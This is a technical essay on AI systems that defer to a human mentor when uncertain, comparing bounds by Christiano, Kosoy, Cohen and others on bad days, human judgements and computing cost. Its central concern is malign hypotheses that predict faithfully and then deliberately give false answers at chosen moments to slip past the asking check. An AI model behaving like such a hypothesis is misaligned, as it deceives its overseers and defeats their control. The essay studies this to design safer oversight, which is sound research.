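The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is very slightly dangerous, and nothing learned in one section helps in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, and the wrong action causes a catastrophe on average once in 40,000 uses. The system makes a million decisions and asks 1,000 questions. At least 90% of the sections never get a question, and the system can only guess there, so it makes about 450,000 wrong decisions. Its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about e^(−450,000/40,000), or roughly 1 in 77,000.

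The second result is positive but needs two assumptions. The first is that the mentor follows a rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn. A class is simple enough if a learner who hears every answer can always limit its mistakes to some fixed number, as halving does. (The smallest such number is the class's **Littlestone dimension**.) The rules in the impossibility proof have no such number, because their independent sections can multiply without limit.

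The other assumption, **local generalisation**, is that an action the mentor chose in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. Each situation is a list of n numbers, and the loss of safety is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

The system gives each rule a weight and usually acts on one of them, chosen at random in proportion to its weight. It also asks the mentor some questions at random and uses the answers to lower the weights of rules that were wrong. Before acting, it looks at past situations where it asked because the situation was unfamiliar, and where the mentor chose the action it is about to take. If none of them is close enough to the present situation, it asks. For example, an email assistant about to send an apology would look for a similar email that the mentor had told it to answer with an apology, and would ask if it found none.

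The first part limits how many mistakes the system makes, and the check limits how harmful each mistake can be. Plaut and colleagues prove that both the regret and the rate of asking then approach zero as T grows. The system never needs feedback on how dangerous its decisions were.

The convergence can be very slow. Leaving out other factors, the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where T is the number of decisions and n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. For a million decisions, that is about 100,000 questions when n is 1 and about 720,000 when n is 10. Describing an email would take many more than ten numbers.

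The check might also fail against a malign hypothesis. An email that sends money to a thief may differ from a harmless one by a single account number. Local generalisation holds in that case only if the measure of distance treats the two emails as very different, so the designers would need a measure that reflects danger as well as wording.

The 2025 paper extends the result to decisions that permanently change the situations the system faces later. It compares the rewards of a system and a mentor that start in the same place and then act independently. If the system ruins its chances of future reward on the first day, its regret therefore includes every reward it misses afterwards. Under similar assumptions, Plaut and colleagues prove that the average regret per step and the rate of asking both approach zero. The number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which is about 530,000 for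 a million steps and n = 10. They say the method is not ready for practical use, partly because it has to measure distances perfectly. Starting with a set of recorded examples could reduce the number of questions considerably, since the mentor would no longer have to cover every kind of situation.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) bases the decision to ask on expected loss. The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, but it starts out believing that rewards could fall as low as −L. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from an unfamiliar plan and much to lose. If even its best plan has an expected value of −1 or less, a mentor takes over for that step. With L = 1,000, a plan that otherwise earns the highest reward reaches this threshold when its chance of permanent disaster is about 0.2%.

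Mentors also take over at random times, with a probability of t^(−1/3) at step t, so that the agent can learn from them. This could mean up to about 15,000 takeovers in the first million steps, most of them lasting several steps. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor almost all the time. They also prove that if a simple test can recognise some kind of event, the agent's own plans won't cause it unless a mentor has caused it first. This covers new kinds of harm that nobody has listed, but not a disaster that only a complicated test could recognise.

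### What happens while the system waits

All of these methods assume that asking is safe. Kosoy lists this among the assumptions of her own proposal and says it should be questioned. Some systems can't simply pause while they wait for an answer, so their designers have to choose a default action. An email assistant might leave the message as a draft, but that is a poor default if the message warns people that their building is on fire.

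The wait also depends on how much the human has to learn before she can answer. According to Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, one advantage of predicting a human's decisions is that she needs no extensive training in advance, because she only has to learn about a decision when someone prompts her. This saves her time overall, but the system may have to wait while she reads up on the case.

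Frequent interruptions are a burden too. Cohen and colleagues describe an imitator by Hoque and others that starts asking when its estimated error rises above one threshold and keeps asking until the error falls below a lower one. It asks more questions in total, but groups them into fewer sessions.

Sometimes there is nobody to ask. Liaw and Plaut (2025) argue in *Learning When Not to Learn* that it may be impractical to give every deployed system a human supervisor. Their system can either do nothing, which is always safe and earns a reward of zero, or follow a task policy that works well in familiar situations. It tries the policy only in situations that are not too far from familiar ones, and stops using it where the evidence already shows harm.

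They also prove that if every situation is very unfamiliar, the system has no safe way to find out whether its policy works there, so it has to go on doing nothing. Doing nothing gives it no information about what would have happened if it had acted. Asking a human does give it information, so the system can safely do nothing while it waits for an answer, but it still needs the answer.

Christiano raised a larger concern in an exchange with Kosoy about the imitator. If many systems work this way, they may all stop to ask at the same time. Copies of one system have the same hypotheses, so a new kind of event that makes one copy uncertain will probably make the others uncertain too. Suppose a million copies each ask one question a week on average, and there are just enough people to answer them. If a banking failure makes every copy ask at once, the last ones will wait a week for an answer,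 perhaps while the bank's customers need help.

If the copies all have the same question, one answer can serve them all, but a mistaken answer would also reach every copy. If their questions differ in important details, people will still have to answer many of them separately.

Kosoy replied that this problem can be left to the AI. She would begin with a single AI project that researches how to organise the world, rather than with trillions of robots acting on predictions of human judgement. She expects the project to find a better solution than people could. A single project would also avoid mass stoppages and could usually wait for an answer. But the plan works only if nobody deploys the robots first.

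## How many wrong decisions and judgements the worst case requires

Until a system has identified the right hypothesis, it will make some wrong decisions or use some human judgements. In simple cases, designers can calculate the maximum number of each.

### Bad days with one judgement a day

Christiano's problem has 100,000 questions a day and one human judgement. Suppose for now that the designers can read every hypothesis, that each hypothesis answers every question with a definite yes or no, and that the human is always correct. The system gives the answer whose hypotheses have more total weight. Call a hypothesis good if all its answers are right, and write g for the total starting weight of the good hypotheses. When a judgement contradicts a hypothesis, the system drops that hypothesis and does not rescale the other weights.

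Each evening the human answers the day's most contested question, meaning the one whose lighter side has the most weight. A limit on the number of bad days follows in four steps:

1. On a bad day, the system gets at least one question wrong. The good hypotheses had that question right, so the other side must have weighed at least as much as they did.
2. That question therefore had a weight of at least g on each side, and so did the most contested question.
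3. The human's answer to the most contested question removes one whole side, with a weight of at least g. It never removes a good hypothesis.
4. The other hypotheses start with a total weight of 1 − g, so there can be at most (1 − g)/g bad days.

If g is 1/1000, the limit is 999 bad days, which Christiano rounds to 1,000. The limit for random checking is about a million. The new limit doesn't depend on the number of questions per day, the property Christiano most wanted, but the argument works only if someone can see how the hypotheses vote.

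The human may never see the question that the system got wrong. For example, the system might wrongly approve a refund while she answers a more contested question about a meeting. Her answer still removes at least g of weight, so the system can't keep making mistakes forever.

With the same starting weight, the halving algorithm makes only about ten mistakes, but it receives a report of each one. Here, nobody tells the human where the mistake was. If a customer reported each wrong refund, she could answer the question about that refund instead, and there would be at most about ten bad days. A reliable way for people to report mistakes could therefore reduce bad days a hundredfold, at least for mistakes that someone notices and survives.

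Without such reports, no method can do much better than 999 in the worst case. Suppose there are 1,024 hypotheses of equal weight and 1,024 special questions that arrive every day, one for each hypothesis. Each hypothesis answers yes to its own question and no to the others. The hypotheses all agree on the rest of the day's questions.

One of the hypotheses is right. The majority answers no to every special question, so the system gets the right hypothesis's question wrong every day until the human answers it. Every special question splits the hypotheses 1,023 to 1, so no score can show which to ask first. Each "no" from the human removes only one hypothesis. If the right hypothesis's question would come last, the system has 1,023 bad days, which is exactly the limit for g = 1/1024. Asking the questions in a random order gives about 512 bad days on average.

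The system could gamble by acting on one of the remaining hypotheses instead of following the majority. The day is good only if the system picks the right one. Even the best series of gambles leaves about 980 bad days in the worst case.

This example explains Christiano's figure of min{2^R, N}. A limit of R = 10 bits allows 2¹⁰ equally weighted hypotheses. Each needs its own question, and there are only N questions a day, so the number of bad days in the worst case is about the smaller of 2^R and N. Each extra bit of R doubles this number until it reaches N = 100,000, at about 17 bits.

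### When the first mistake could be a catastrophe

A thousand bad days are too many if any of them could be disastrous. The system can avoid them all by asking whenever the hypotheses disagree, but it may then ask a great many questions. Christiano described how many in a discussion of Michael Cohen's February 2021 forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The post presented the imitator that asks the human with its leftover probability. Inner alignment is the problem of making sure that training doesn't select a model with aims of its own.

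Christiano's hard case has K decisions and K hypotheses, one of which is right. On one decision, all the wrong hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action and only the right one recommends against it. On each of the other decisions, a different wrong hypothesis recommends against a safe action that the rest recommend. Nobody knows which decision is the one with the catastrophic action.

With 1,000 hypotheses, every decision has one hypothesis that disagrees with a large majority. Following the majority would be correct 999 times and catastrophic once. The system can't tell which objection matters, so it has to request a human judgement each time. Cohen pointed out that the decisions are not perfectly symmetrical, because the answers remove hypotheses along the way, but he accepted the conclusion. The number of judgements grows in proportion to 1/g.

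For a predictor that considers every possible program, g may be extremely small. Christiano thought the starting weight of a correct model of a human was probably below 2^(−10¹⁴), in which case 1/g would have about 30 trillion digits. Results in learning theory usually depend on log(1/g) instead, which would be 10¹⁴ here. Christiano therefore expected designers to train the predictor on existing data before letting it act.

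He also asked how closely an imitator could match the human's own safety. Christiano thought that keeping its chance of a catastrophe to at most 1 + ε times the human's would take at least about 1/ε judgements, and Cohen doubted that anyone could do better. If ε were 1%, that would mean at least about 100 judgements. If a plan that combines many predictions needs ε to be as small as 1/N, as Christiano feared, it would take 100,000 judgements or more. Cohen had not proved that his imitator could achieve such a ratio. His closest result had a constant factor of about 40 and also depended on the right model's starting weight. He was 75% confident that this was a weakness of the proof and not of the method.

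### Whether wrong models would make their mistakes together

Cohen called the hard case preposterous as a description of the real world. If the predictor first observed a particular paragraph of text, he expected that at least half of the models that started with more weight than the right one would have predicted something else. As long as each observation kept removing half of the remaining heavier models, the amount of data needed would grow only with log(1/g).

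Eventually, the only wrong models left might be malign ones, which can predict the human's answers but deliberately give different ones, each model at a different time. By then the right model would have gained a lot of weight. Its share would be roughly its starting weight divided by that of the malign models, so the number of further judgements would depend on this ratio and not on 1/g.

Cohen thought that even malign models would often depart together, since a false prediction does more damage at some moments than at others. Ruling out a million malign models could take a million judgements if they depart one at a time, but 20 are enough if half of the remaining models depart together each time.

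Christiano replied that a theorem about safety should include this argument if the safety depends on it. Cohen agreed, but said the argument might be very hard to formalise except by writing his English version in mathematics and calling it "Assumption 2".

Christiano also doubted that malign models would concentrate their false predictions at the same moments. A false prediction is useful to a malign model only if the system might act on it without asking, so the model gains little by making one when the system is almost certain to ask. He imagined a billion competent malign models and designers willing to ask a billion questions. If the designers tried to guard the best opportunities, some model could still use one that was only slightly worse. The designers should therefore expect to lose at least as much as they would from a false prediction at the billionth-best opportunity.

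In Cohen's method, the system asks the human when the models disagree, so a malign model triggers a question by departing from the others. The designers therefore don't have to guess which moments need a human's judgement. Cohen saw no reason for a malign model to depart, because it would gain nothing itself, though it would use up some of the human's time and perhaps make things easier for other malign models.

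The two arguments assume different limits on asking for human judgements. If the system can always ask, malign models can waste judgements but can't control an important decision. If it runs out of judgements and has to act anyway, as Christiano assumed, the malign models' later departures can succeed. With only one judgement a day, a second disputed decision on the same day would be dangerous unless the system could postpone it. Cohen preferred to consider what share of decisions people would tolerate being asked about over the long run, rather than a fixed total.

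### Kosoy's voting rule

Kosoy found a way to ask less often if malign hypotheses have little weight. Her rule uses two numbers that the designers must know in advance. The right hypothesis has a starting weight of at least g, and all the malign hypotheses together have a starting weight of at most m. The system first discards every hypothesis with a starting weight below g. For each question, it then does the following:

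1. It adds up the starting weights of the surviving hypotheses that answer yes, and of those that answer no.
2. If one answer leads by more than m, or if no surviving hypothesis supports the other answer, it acts on the leading answer.
3. Otherwise it asks the human and drops every hypothesis that was wrong.

The margin works because removing all the malign hypotheses would change the lead by at most m. If the lead is greater than m, the same option would win without them. Suppose m is 0.01. If "approve" has a weight of 0.70 and "reject" has 0.30, the system approves the email. If the weights are 0.502 and 0.498, the lead is only 0.004, so malign hypotheses might have decided the vote and the system asks.

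The limit on questions has two parts, and the first covers the answers needed to bring the total surviving weight, S, down to roughly m. When the system asks a question, the weights on the two sides differ by at most m, so the answer leaves at most (S + m)/2. While S is much larger than m, each answer removes nearly half of it, so this part takes about log₂(1/m) answers.

After that, one side can hardly lead by more than m, so the system asks at almost every disagreement. Each answer removes at least one hypothesis with a weight of g or more. A total weight of m can contain at most m/g of these. Leaving out constant factors, the number of judgements is therefore about

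log₂(1/m) + m/g.

With m = 0.01 and g = 0.0001, this is 6.6 + 100, or about 107. A more careful count, which allows for the margin in the first part, gives at most 113. Asking at every disagreement could require about 1/g = 10,000. The table shows how the total changes with m when g stays at 0.0001.

| Maximum weight of malign hypotheses, m | log₂(1/m) | m/g | Judgements, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
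| 0.0001 | 13.3 | 1 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 100 | 107 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5,000 | 5,001 |

The rule does not reduce the number of judgements needed in Christiano's hard case, where every hypothesis but one is malign and all have equal weight. The ratio m/g is then K − 1, so the system still needs about K judgements. Kosoy's limit is lower only because she assumes that such cases make up a small part of the total weight.

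Her proof also makes several other assumptions. Three simplify the mathematics, and she was fairly sure that removing them would be mostly a technical matter:

- There are only two possible answers.
- Every hypothesis gives definite answers.
- The predictor gives the most likely answer and doesn't choose one at random.

The assumptions about safety are harder to justify:

- The designers know suitable values of g and m. Kosoy admitted that these are not easy to find, but expected any alignment method to need numbers of this kind.
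- A predictor is safe if it uses any part of the original list that contains no malign hypotheses.
- Asking the human never makes safe behaviour unsafe.

The second of these safety assumptions may fail even if each hypothesis is harmless, because a series of actions can be dangerous when each action comes from a different hypothesis. For example, a system might send a caller an account number because one hypothesis predicts that the password will remain secret. It might then send the password because another hypothesis predicts that the caller doesn't have the account number. The caller would then have access to the account. Kosoy herself called a similar assumption cheating for this reason, and suggested assuming instead that any dangerous strategy would take a long program to describe, even given a description of the human.

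Kosoy's limit also excludes ordinary mistakes. Suppose non-malign hypotheses with a weight of 0.7 wrongly predict that the overseer likes long emails. They have a clear lead, so the system sends long emails without asking for a judgement, and it could repeat the mistake every day. This is safe under her assumptions, but designers would still want random checks to catch it.

Christiano agreed that the rule settled the number of judgements for a Bayesian predictor and a human with definite answers. If the human's answers are partly random, a malign hypothesis can make small changes to the probabilities instead of giving a plainly false answer. He expected the number of judgements to grow with (m/g)² in that case, which would be 10,000 in the example with m = 0.01. Cohen was less sure that the result would carry over so easily, because the chance of asking can shrink, as it does for his own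 imitator, without the questions ever stopping.

### How much weight malign hypotheses might have

Whether 107 is realistic depends on m/g, the ratio of the malign hypotheses' weight to that of the right one. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano thought there was a significant probability that this ratio is 2¹⁰⁰ or more, and believed Yudkowsky would agree. Making 2¹⁰⁰ judgements at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years.

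In Solomonoff induction, each extra bit in a program's description halves its starting weight, so a program 100 bits shorter than another starts with 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight. Christiano pointed out that if the models are a trillion bits long, 100 bits is only one part in ten billion. He thought it would be surprising if the shortest intended model and the shortest malign model differed in length by less than that.

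Cohen's best guess was that the malign model would be longer than the benign one. The malign model has to compute both the right answer and when to give a false one. The part that computes the right answer is a complete model in itself, so it should be shorter than the whole. If this is correct, the designers can use the shortest model that fits the data, and Christiano said they would then need no further solution to inner alignment.

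But a program can be shorter than what it produces. A compressed file and the program that unpacks it may be far smaller than the unpacked file. Similarly, a malign hypothesis might describe a universe with simple physical laws in which intelligent beings evolve and work out how the human behaves. Running that hypothesis as a program would then produce a description of the human that nobody had to write into it. Cohen still favoured his original view but was willing to assume, for the sake of discussion, that it was wrong.

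Cohen also argued that a large total weight needn't require many judgements, because one answer can remove a single malign model even if it has a thousand times the right model's weight. Christiano replied that if one malign model is 100 bits shorter than the right one, there must be around 2¹⁰⁰ malign models no longer than the right one. They could be made, for example, by adding up to 100 meaningless bits to the short model in every possible way. Some of the added bits could also be useful, perhaps by setting the time of the false prediction, and then a single answer would not remove all the variants. Cohen accepted this.

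Demski (2021), in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, also doubts that short descriptions favour harmless hypotheses. A model that predicts the real world has to describe people who have goals and make plans, so a malign model may need few extra bits for its own goals and plans. Adding a short piece of code may even be enough to turn any hypothesis into a malign one.

That last possibility doesn't by itself lead to a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰. If the extra code takes 20 bits, the malign version has about a millionth of the original's weight. About a million pieces of code have that length, so even if all of them worked, the malign versions together would weigh only about as much as the original. A ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ requires malign hypotheses that are much shorter than the right one, as in the example of the evolved beings.

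Kosoy at first gave a general reason not to worry about a high ratio. If the laws of the universe don't become much simpler to describe as part of a malign simulation, m/g shouldn't be large. If they do, people are probably already living in such a simulation and have bigger problems than AI. Christiano objected that this argument requires the predictor's starting weights to match the probabilities people should assign. The simplest algorithm that predicts well on a given computer might reason about which parts of reality are important, but that doesn't mean reality works that way.

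Kosoy later marked her argument as wrong because of what she calls **bridge rules**. To predict a predictor's data, a hypothesis needs both a description of the physical universe and a bridge rule that specifies where in the universe the data come from, such as one camera on one planet at one time. A malign hypothesis can do this more briefly, by saying that the data come from wherever an attacker would gain most by controlling a predictor. If an ordinary bridge rule took 150 bits and this one took 50, the malign hypothesis would gain a factor of 2¹⁰⁰.

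She then sketched a new way to set the starting weights, which removes this advantage. It amounts to choosing each hypothesis at random as follows:

1. Choose a program from the Solomonoff weights. This represents the laws of physics.
2. Choose a number n from a distribution with a very high average, such as one proportional to n^(−1−α) with α close to zero.
3. Choose a random finite automaton with n states. This is a simple machine that reads symbols one by one and changes state according to a fixed table. It represents the bridge rule.
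4. Run the program's output through the automaton.

Large automata are common under this scheme, so a bridge rule only has to be easy to compute and can be long without the usual penalty. A shorter rule therefore gives the malign hypothesis little advantage. Kosoy hoped to turn this into a theorem that two agents in the same universe would reach similar conclusions if they had these starting weights and roughly the same information.

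Christiano had tried something similar and run into trouble with hypotheses about giant universes that carry out every possible computation. Such a universe is very simple to describe, and an unrestricted bridge rule could then select whichever computation fits the data. Kosoy replied that making this selection lowers the hypothesis's probability. If the selection needs a particular set of s states, the chance of finding it inside a random automaton with n states is about n^(−s). For 100 states inside an automaton of 1,000, that is 10⁻³⁰⁰, whereas the probability of a particular 100-bit ordinary program is about 10⁻³⁰. Moving the whole description into the bridge rule would therefore make the hypothesis much less likely.

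This answers one objection, but Christiano still worried that the weights might be wrong in other ways, for example because of the programming language that defines them, and that an attacker might exploit any remaining gap. Kosoy thought most gaps would be harmless. If the weights favour a certain kind of universe, the attackers they favour will also come from such universes and will probably share the bias. They will then aim at universes like their own, so the bias should affect m and g in much the same way.

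Christiano preferred to make the predictor at least as good at reasoning as any attacker described by one of its hypotheses. If the attacker could work out that some decisions were especially important, the predictor should be able to do so too, and take more care over them. Kosoy said she did not understand the proposal. Neither had calculated m/g for an actual predictor, so the examples with ratios of 1 and 100 show what the rule could achieve and are not estimates of what designers should expect.

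Another way to change the weights is to penalise hypotheses that take a long time to run, since simulating a whole civilisation is slow. Demski argues that this may not help. A human brain uses about the same computing power for each new answer, so a penalty strict enough to exclude that kind of intelligence would also exclude useful predictors. And if a malign hypothesis needs one long calculation before it departs from correct predictions, it can spread the work over months of ordinary predictions.

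### The computing cost of keeping many hypotheses

Even if human judgements took no time or effort, the system would still have to run the hypotheses to find out whether they disagree. Christiano compared training a neural network to searching for the single most probable hypothesis. He expected efficient systems to run one hypothesis most of the time, and estimated that Kosoy's rule would multiply the computation needed by about m/g. If m/g were 100, answering 100,000 questions a day would take 10 million predictions, and if it were 2¹⁰⁰, the system could not answer a single question.

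Running only the most probable hypothesis takes less computation but can lead to far more mistakes. Cohen pointed out that a full Bayesian predictor's error limit depends on log(1/g), while a single-hypothesis predictor's depends on 1/g. Suppose there are 1,024 hypotheses of nearly equal weight and the system learns the right answer after every decision. If each wrong hypothesis fails just when it reaches the top of the list, the single-hypothesis predictor makes 1,023 mistakes, while the halving algorithm makes at most ten.

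Keeping a short list can also lose the right hypothesis. A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* imagined ten billion models with equal starting weights. One is right, and the others make the same predictions until a chosen moment, when they all recommend killing the human. If Cohen's threshold α is 10⁻⁴, the imitator consults only 10,000 of the models. All ten billion have predicted equally well, so the right one has a one in a million chance of being on the list. The imitator would probably find complete agreement and act without asking the human. A threshold of 10⁻¹¹ would keep the right model on the list, but the imitator would then have to consult all ten billion.

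Kosoy hoped that better algorithms would avoid this problem. She noted that a malign hypothesis is itself an efficient program that considers at least two possibilities: its own situation and the universe it is trying to deceive. An efficient predictor should therefore also be able to consider several hypotheses. Christiano replied that nobody knew how to write such an algorithm. The malign program also has an easier task, because it can reason about a short list of possibilities, while the predictor has to keep enough of them to be sure of including the right one.

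Kosoy answered that the predictor might not have to find the right hypothesis directly. If it finds a malign hypothesis that has worked out the right one, it might be able to extract the right one from the malign one. She thought this was plausible but did not know how to prove it.

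## When the predictor does not reveal its hypotheses

The voting rules above require seeing how each hypothesis answers each question. An opaque predictor gives only the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions. If every hypothesis gives a definite yes or no, this average is enough to show how the weight is split between the two answers. For example, when an exact Bayesian mixture gives "yes" a probability of 30%, the hypotheses that answer yes hold 30% of the weight. The most contested question is therefore the one whose prediction is closest to 50%, and the limit of about 1,000 bad days still applies.

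Human answers are rarely so definite. An opaque predictor's output is 50% for both email A, the Tuesday meeting, and email B, the admitted fault. The accuracy and sales hypotheses each give 50% for email A, but they give 95% and 5% for email B. Designers can't calculate the expected information gain from the predictor's output alone, because the gain also depends on how uncertain each hypothesis is.

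A day is bad because of the gap between the predictor's expected log loss and GoodEnough's, but the output shows only the loss expected under the predictor's own probabilities. If GoodEnough is the accuracy hypothesis, the gap is zero on email A and 0.71 bits on email B. The human's answer doesn't help the designers tell the two cases apart, because the predictor loses exactly 1 bit on either email whatever she says.

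### Asking for the questions it will get wrong

A powerful predictor may be able to forecast its own failures. Christiano therefore considered using it to generate questions that it will answer badly, and asking the human those questions. If the predictor answers them badly, training makes rapid progress. Its total excess loss can't exceed R = 10 bits, so it can incur an extra bit of loss at most about ten times.

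The predictor might instead answer the generated question well when it would have answered some other question badly. It has then forecast its own failures poorly. Christiano was willing to assume that GoodEnough can forecast these failures accurately, so training can correct this mistake too. But progress may be exponentially slower, hence his figure of 2ᴿ. The hard case with 1,024 hypotheses probably shows why. If each hypothesis forecasts a different failure, a question that turns out to be harmless counts against only one of them, and the search can take about a thousand days.

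The attempt fails because each generated question has to be scored by how well the predictor answers it, and the obvious score, the log loss on the human's answer, is also high when the answer is random. Suppose a generated question asks the overseer to type any six digits that come into her head. If she types them at random, the predictor loses about 20 bits, and so would GoodEnough. Training would then favour more questions like this, even though her answers would contain no information about which emails she approves.

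Marking by the gap would avoid this, but it requires GoodEnough's prediction for the same question. Christiano only assumes that GoodEnough exists, and nobody can run it. The predictor's own estimate of the gap can't replace the real one, because a confidently wrong predictor will estimate a small gap. Christiano knew of several standard scores for active learning, but none seemed to work in the worst case.

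He left solutions a lot of room. Short of assuming that GoodEnough predicts the human perfectly, they may use:

- **Self-prediction.** The designers may have the predictor forecast its own answer to a question and use the forecast in place of the answer. Christiano called this example silly, but it shows how freely a solution may change the procedure.
- **Conditioning out of order.** They may ask what will happen today, given that some event occurs tomorrow. Predictions may also span many days, although each day's questions are separate.
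- **Questions from another distribution.** The predictor may generate the question for the human, which need not resemble the day's work.

Christiano suggested a reflective oracle machine as a formal model of a predictor that can forecast itself. This is an idealised computer that can reason about worlds containing computers as powerful as itself.

Self-prediction is less dependable in real models. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) describes language models fine-tuned to predict their own tendency to agree with statements. The training made them much better at this, but it also changed the tendency. The change was largest in a Llama model, whose predictions partly described the model as it was before fine-tuning. A predictor that learns from a new judgement every day could also end up partly describing an earlier version of itself.

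A model's ratings of its own knowledge can also be misleading when it repeats the same mistake. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a model with seven billion parameters to rate whether it knew the answer to a trivia question. Among 1,149 questions on which all 16 of the model's sampled answers were wrong, the ratings tended to be higher when it repeated the same wrong answer more often, with a rank correlation of 0.24. The relationship is weak, but a question generator based on such ratings would tend to miss the model's most consistent errors.

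### Predicting two answers instead of one

If a predictor does not reveal its hypotheses, we can partly get around this by asking it to predict two independent answers to the same question, as in the earlier example of the rabbit and the duck. Under both the accuracy and sales hypotheses, two answers to email B match with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Two answers to email A match only half the time.

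| Email | One answer is yes | Both yes | Both no | They differ | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: suggests Tuesday | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| B: admits a fault | 50% | 45.25% | 45.25% | 9.5% | 90.5% |

The designers can get the same information from two single predictions. They ask for the probability of "yes", and then for the probability of "yes" given that another person has already said yes. For email A, the probability stays at 50%. For email B, it rises from 50% to 90.5%, because the first answer is strong evidence about which hypothesis is right. Christiano allows conditioning out of order, so the answer treated as known could be one that arrives tomorrow.

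For an exact mixture, the connection to disagreement takes a few lines to prove. Let hypothesis i have weight wᵢ and give "yes" a probability of pᵢ, and write p̄ for the predictor's overall probability, Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ. If each hypothesis treats the two answers as independent, hypothesis i gives two yeses a probability of pᵢ². The predictor therefore gives them Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ². The **covariance** of the two answers is the amount by which this exceeds the figure for independent answers:

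P(yes, yes) − P(yes)² = Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ² − p̄² = Σᵢ wᵢ(pᵢ − p̄)².

The last expression is the variance of the hypotheses' predictions. It is 0 for email A, 0.2025 for email B and 0.038 for email C, the dull product description. Expected information gain ranks the three emails in the same order. The designers can therefore measure how much the hypotheses disagree without seeing any of them.

The two answers must be independent once the question is fixed. If the same overseer considers the Tuesday meeting twice in one afternoon, she will find the same gap in the diary both times. Her answers to email A will then nearly always match, and the email will look as informative as email B. It would be better to predict her answers to the same email in two different months, or the answers of two people who apply the same standards.

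### Networks trained on pairs

A Bayesian mixture supplies joint predictions automatically, but a network trained only on single answers does not, and it cannot learn to make them from more single answers. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a group of X-rays for which a network puts the chance of needing a cast at 50%. With one doctor's opinion per scan, half the labels are yes and half are no, whether the scans are ambiguous or the network has failed to tell clear cases apart. A second opinion on each scan distinguishes the two possibilities, because the doctors differ only about ambiguous scans.

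Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turned this into a method of training. Their network learns to predict one person's answer, and then a second person's answer with the first in view. They compare it to a student who can look at a neighbour's paper. Looking helps a student who doesn't know the answer, but an expert gains nothing from it. The variance for an answer y is

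V(y) = P(y) × [P(y again, given y) − P(y)].

For a "yes" to email B, this is 0.5 × (0.905 − 0.5) = 0.2025, the same as the covariance.

The main theorem assumes that the network's predictions of pairs are **calibrated**, meaning that pairs to which it gives a probability of, say, 30% occur 30% of the time. V then equals the average squared difference between the network's probability and the true one. This is close to the gap Christiano wanted to measure, but it compares the predictor with the truth rather than with GoodEnough, and it averages over all the questions that the network treats alike. The theorem assumes nothing about how people choose their answers.

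Johnson and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. A network had to predict what share of people would choose each of ten labels. They pretrained the network on another set, trained it on half of the photographs, and tested it on the rest. In a harder version, they added extra classes and scrambled the middle of each picture. The table compares each method's estimate of its own squared error with the actual error.

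| Method | Predicted error | Actual error | Predicted, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Best network trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's predicted error stayed the same while its actual error nearly tripled. Its members had presumably made similar errors, so their predictions still agreed. The pair-trained network could detect its failures because it had learned from real second answers how much it was missing.

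The method also worked for short texts. Johnson and colleagues trained a language model with 19 million parameters to make true statements about requested digits of π. They measured its confidence in a statement as P(y) divided by P(y again, given y), which is 1 if seeing the statement first does not change its probability. For the 2,506th digit, which the model had not learned, its confidence was 0.09 for a statement that the digit was seven and 0.53 for a statement that it was even, close to the 0.1 and 0.5 expected from guessing. But the measure sometimes went above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and occasionally above 10,000. This tended to happen when the first statement was malformed.

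In a third test, closer to a system that acts, experts walked to a goal and sometimes took a shortcut across a frozen lake. They always knew which part of the ice was unsafe, but the imitating model could see the unsafe patch only half the time. An ordinary imitator would have crossed at random when the patch was hidden. Johnson and colleagues trained their imitator on pairs of walks with the patch in the same place, and rejected any path on which the imitator's confidence differed from 1 by more than 0.05. It then took the shortcut when it could see the patch and went round the lake when it couldn't, though it had never observed an accident.

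Two answers reveal only the variance of the hypotheses' predictions, which can be the same in very different situations. Suppose half of the weight gives "yes" a probability of 40% and half gives it 60%. Or suppose 96% of the weight gives "yes" a probability of 50%, 2% gives it 100% and 2% gives it 0%. The variance is 0.01 in both cases. A designer who worries about a few extreme hypotheses would want to know which case applies, but even three answers can't distinguish them. Four answers barely can, because the chance of four yeses is 7.76% in the first case and 8% in the second.

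Ahdritz and colleagues therefore extend the theory to k independent answers per question. They call a predictor higher-order calibrated if the mixture of probabilities it predicts matches the real mixture among the questions it treats alike. Designers can approximate this with k answers per question, and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. Two answers are enough if designers measure uncertainty by variance rather than entropy. However, the number of examples needed for the researchers' correction procedure grows as the number of possible answers raised to the power k. Some outcomes also occur only once, such as what happens to a patient after treatment, so nobody can collect a second answer.

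Designers who already have an ensemble may be able to correct its uncertainty without retraining it. In *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) add a little random noise to the ensemble's outputs, which makes the estimation possible, and then fit a correction to pairs of labels. In one test on artificial data, they used 20 networks, each trained on only 24 examples. The correlation between the networks' disagreement and the true uncertainty was only 0.10. After a correction based on 20,000 pairs, it rose to 0.74, and the calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.04.

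Ciosek and colleagues also used real labels from 300 items about the weather, each with 20 people's votes. The task was to find items on which two more people would disagree. When only 5% of the items could be checked, choosing them by the corrected scores yielded 46.4 disagreements per 100 items checked. Correcting only the average prediction yielded 30.9, and perfect knowledge would have yielded 49.8. They had constructed the scores so that the average and the variance were each useless alone, so the advantage will probably be smaller in ordinary use. Designers looking for informative questions would instead use the scores to avoid items on which people simply differ.

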